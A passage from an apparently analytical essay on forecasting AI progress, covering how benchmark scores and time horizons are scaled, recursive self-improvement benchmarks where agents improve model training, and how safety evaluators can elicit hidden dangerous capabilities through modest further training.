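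A more serious problem, raised by Reed (2026) in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is that most work leaves no record a model could practice on. Code is unusual because the text is the work. For most other jobs, the available text only describes or advises, and learning from it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed argues that simulation can't supply the missing practice when success depends on how customers, voters or opponents will react, because nobody knows that in advance. On this view, new abilities arrive one area at a time, as companies put models to work and collect the results.

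The argument is strongest for work such as negotiation, where other people decide the outcome and feedback is slow, and weaker for the large amount of office work with stable requirements. Mehta and colleagues' experiment also counts against Reed's stronger claim that AI becomes good at what it has practiced, because training on office tasks improved performance on software tasks, although by less than 6 points.

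*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for much of the progress that people credit to better algorithms. If so, some pretraining gains also come from people choosing and preparing material for particular skills. Showing that a gain came before post-training would then be only moderate evidence that it will appear in areas the data did not cover.

### Why points on a benchmark are not a rate of progress

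Even if a forecaster knows the source of a gain, its size may not have a clear meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

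Converting scores to the ECI doesn't solve this. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, its S-shaped curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Epoch AI chose that curve, and Lewis notes that a different one fits the scores about as well. The distances between models depend on which curve is used, though their order is fairly secure.

METR's time horizon uses real units, minutes of human work, but equal increases in minutes don't represent equal increases in capability either. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, which corresponds to solving about 8% more of METR's tasks.

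A steady improvement can look like an acceleration. In an invented series of five models, each model is 2 percentage points more likely than the last to get a single step right. A task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and errors are independent.

| Success per step | Score on 20-step tasks | Steps in a task the model completes half the time | Growth in that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 | |
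| 92% | 19% | 8.3 | 26% |
| 94% | 29% | 11.2 | 35% |
| 96% | 44% | 17.0 | 52% |
| 98% | 67% | 34.3 | 102% |

Progress is constant in the first column and accelerates in the others. One could reasonably argue that the acceleration is real, because the last model makes half as many errors as the one before it, while the second model makes only a fifth fewer errors than the first. We can't tell from the numbers alone which column measures capability.

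Lewis applies this reasoning to the apparent acceleration of 2024 in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs. The trend steepens roughly when models finish the short tasks and start to make progress on the long ones. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability, as in the table, so steady improvement could produce the steepening.

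The ECI trend may have changed slope for a similar reason. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If so, the two trends would share a measurement flaw and would not confirm each other.

Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, because the ECI's equation may correct for the sharper benchmarks, as intended. There is also some evidence of a real speedup, since nostalgebraist found that Anthropic's trend sped up more than a year after OpenAI's. A change in the tests would probably have affected both companies at closer to the same time. So it is reasonable to think that reasoning models sped up progress, but not to rely on the estimate that they more than doubled its pace. The same caution applies to Ivanov's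 estimate that about half of progress happened among models whose bases predict equally well, because a different scale would change that share.

Forecasts are easier to check when they name an outcome. For example, "A model will close a company's monthly accounts without a material error in 19 months out of 20, for under $500" can be checked without a unit of capability. Lewis also favors concrete indicators, and considers economic ones the least bad summary of AI in general.

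### Whether AI research speeds up one source more than the other

AI systems now help develop their successors, which could change how much each source contributes. On December 2, 2026, the data company Scale AI released RSI Bench, which directly tests this work. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to designing model architectures. An agent starts from a working baseline, runs experiments for up to 12 hours on one H100 GPU or the equivalent, and submits its best version for a hidden test.

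The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 remaining points, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of 13 models, averaging 29.7% over three attempts at each task, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%. No model averaged above 6.2% on pretraining tasks, but agents made more progress on post-training and infrastructure.

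Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI will speed up post-training first, so agentic scores would rise sooner than general quality and the gap between them could widen. But the scale may understate progress on pretraining, because it sometimes sets the best possible result at a loss of zero. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, since nobody can predict every word. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.70, an agent that lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.94 has made 20% of the achievable reduction, but only 6% of the reduction needed to reach zero.

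The order is reversed on another benchmark, Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026). In one task, agents had 24 hours to improve a small language model's training program. Fable 5.2 reduced the loss from 1.370 to 0.823 bits per byte, slightly better than a published human result of 0.85. This closed 40% of the gap to zero, or 71% of the gap to 0.6, which Vals AI treats as the best possible loss. On the index's post-training task, the best agent raised a model's score on financial research from 35.4% to 44.5%, closing 14% of the gap to a perfect score, and 20 of the 27 agents made no improvement.

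This doesn't establish that agents are better at pretraining, because the starting program was weak and agents could use years of research published after the 2019 human result. Each comparison also uses only one task. Still, the results from the two benchmarks are too inconsistent to support a forecast that AI will speed up post-training much more than pretraining.

Both benchmarks also test agents working alone on small experiments, but at an AI company, agents can speed up research by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the direction. OpenAI's prediction loss began falling much faster in 2026, even though the best agents still score poorly on RSI Bench's pretraining tasks. Rapid pretraining progress therefore does not require agents that can do the research alone.

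The low scores also don't rule out a general acceleration. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two researchers list reasons that one could fail to last, including shortages of data or computing and the possibility that AI becomes good at research and development without improving as much elsewhere. They find none of the evidence overwhelming and can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

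### Consequences for safety evaluation

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. A low score may mean the model lacks the ability, or only that nobody has trained it for that kind of task. If only the training is missing, the developer could add it in the next update without a new base model, and anyone with access to the weights could add it too.

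The financial research task in Vals AI's index is a harmless example. The original Qwen model left out a required argument in about 84% of its early calls to a search tool. Claude Opus 5 wrote training examples aimed at that mistake, which cut the rate to 35% in an early check. The final version scored 42.2%, up from 35.4%. Fable 5.1 reached 40.0% by adding instructions about finance, without changing the weights. In a test of hacking skills, a mistake like this would make a model look safer than it is.

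Evaluators should therefore test what a model can do after modest further training. They can correct formatting and tool errors, improve the instructions, fine-tune the model on similar tasks that aren't in the test, and report the score after each step. The amount of training should match the threat. Someone with an open-weight model may have weeks and many GPUs to train it, while a customer of a closed model may be able to change only the prompt. Modest training also has limits, and in PostTrainBench it helped far more with function calling than with competition mathematics.

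Evaluators can get an early warning without training a model by having it attempt a dangerous task many times. Barber and Denain's sources want RL tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, so that RL has a success to reinforce. If a model completes a dangerous task once in 64 attempts, RL could probably make it much more reliable. If the model fails all 64, that is not strong reassurance, because an evaluator needs about 150 straight failures to rule out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence.

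Evaluators also can't infer much about a model's abilities in other areas from a high score in one until they know what produced it. If a new model is much better at hacking because it was built on a better base model, its knowledge of dangerous biology may have improved as well, but that knowledge may hardly have changed if the developer bought thousands of security tasks to train it on. Evaluators who can't see the training should test each area separately, and developers can help by telling them which areas the RL tasks covered.

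For the same reason, no single measure is a safe trigger for extra precautions. A large gain in one dangerous skill might barely move a general index like the ECI. A limit based only on log-perplexity would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3.
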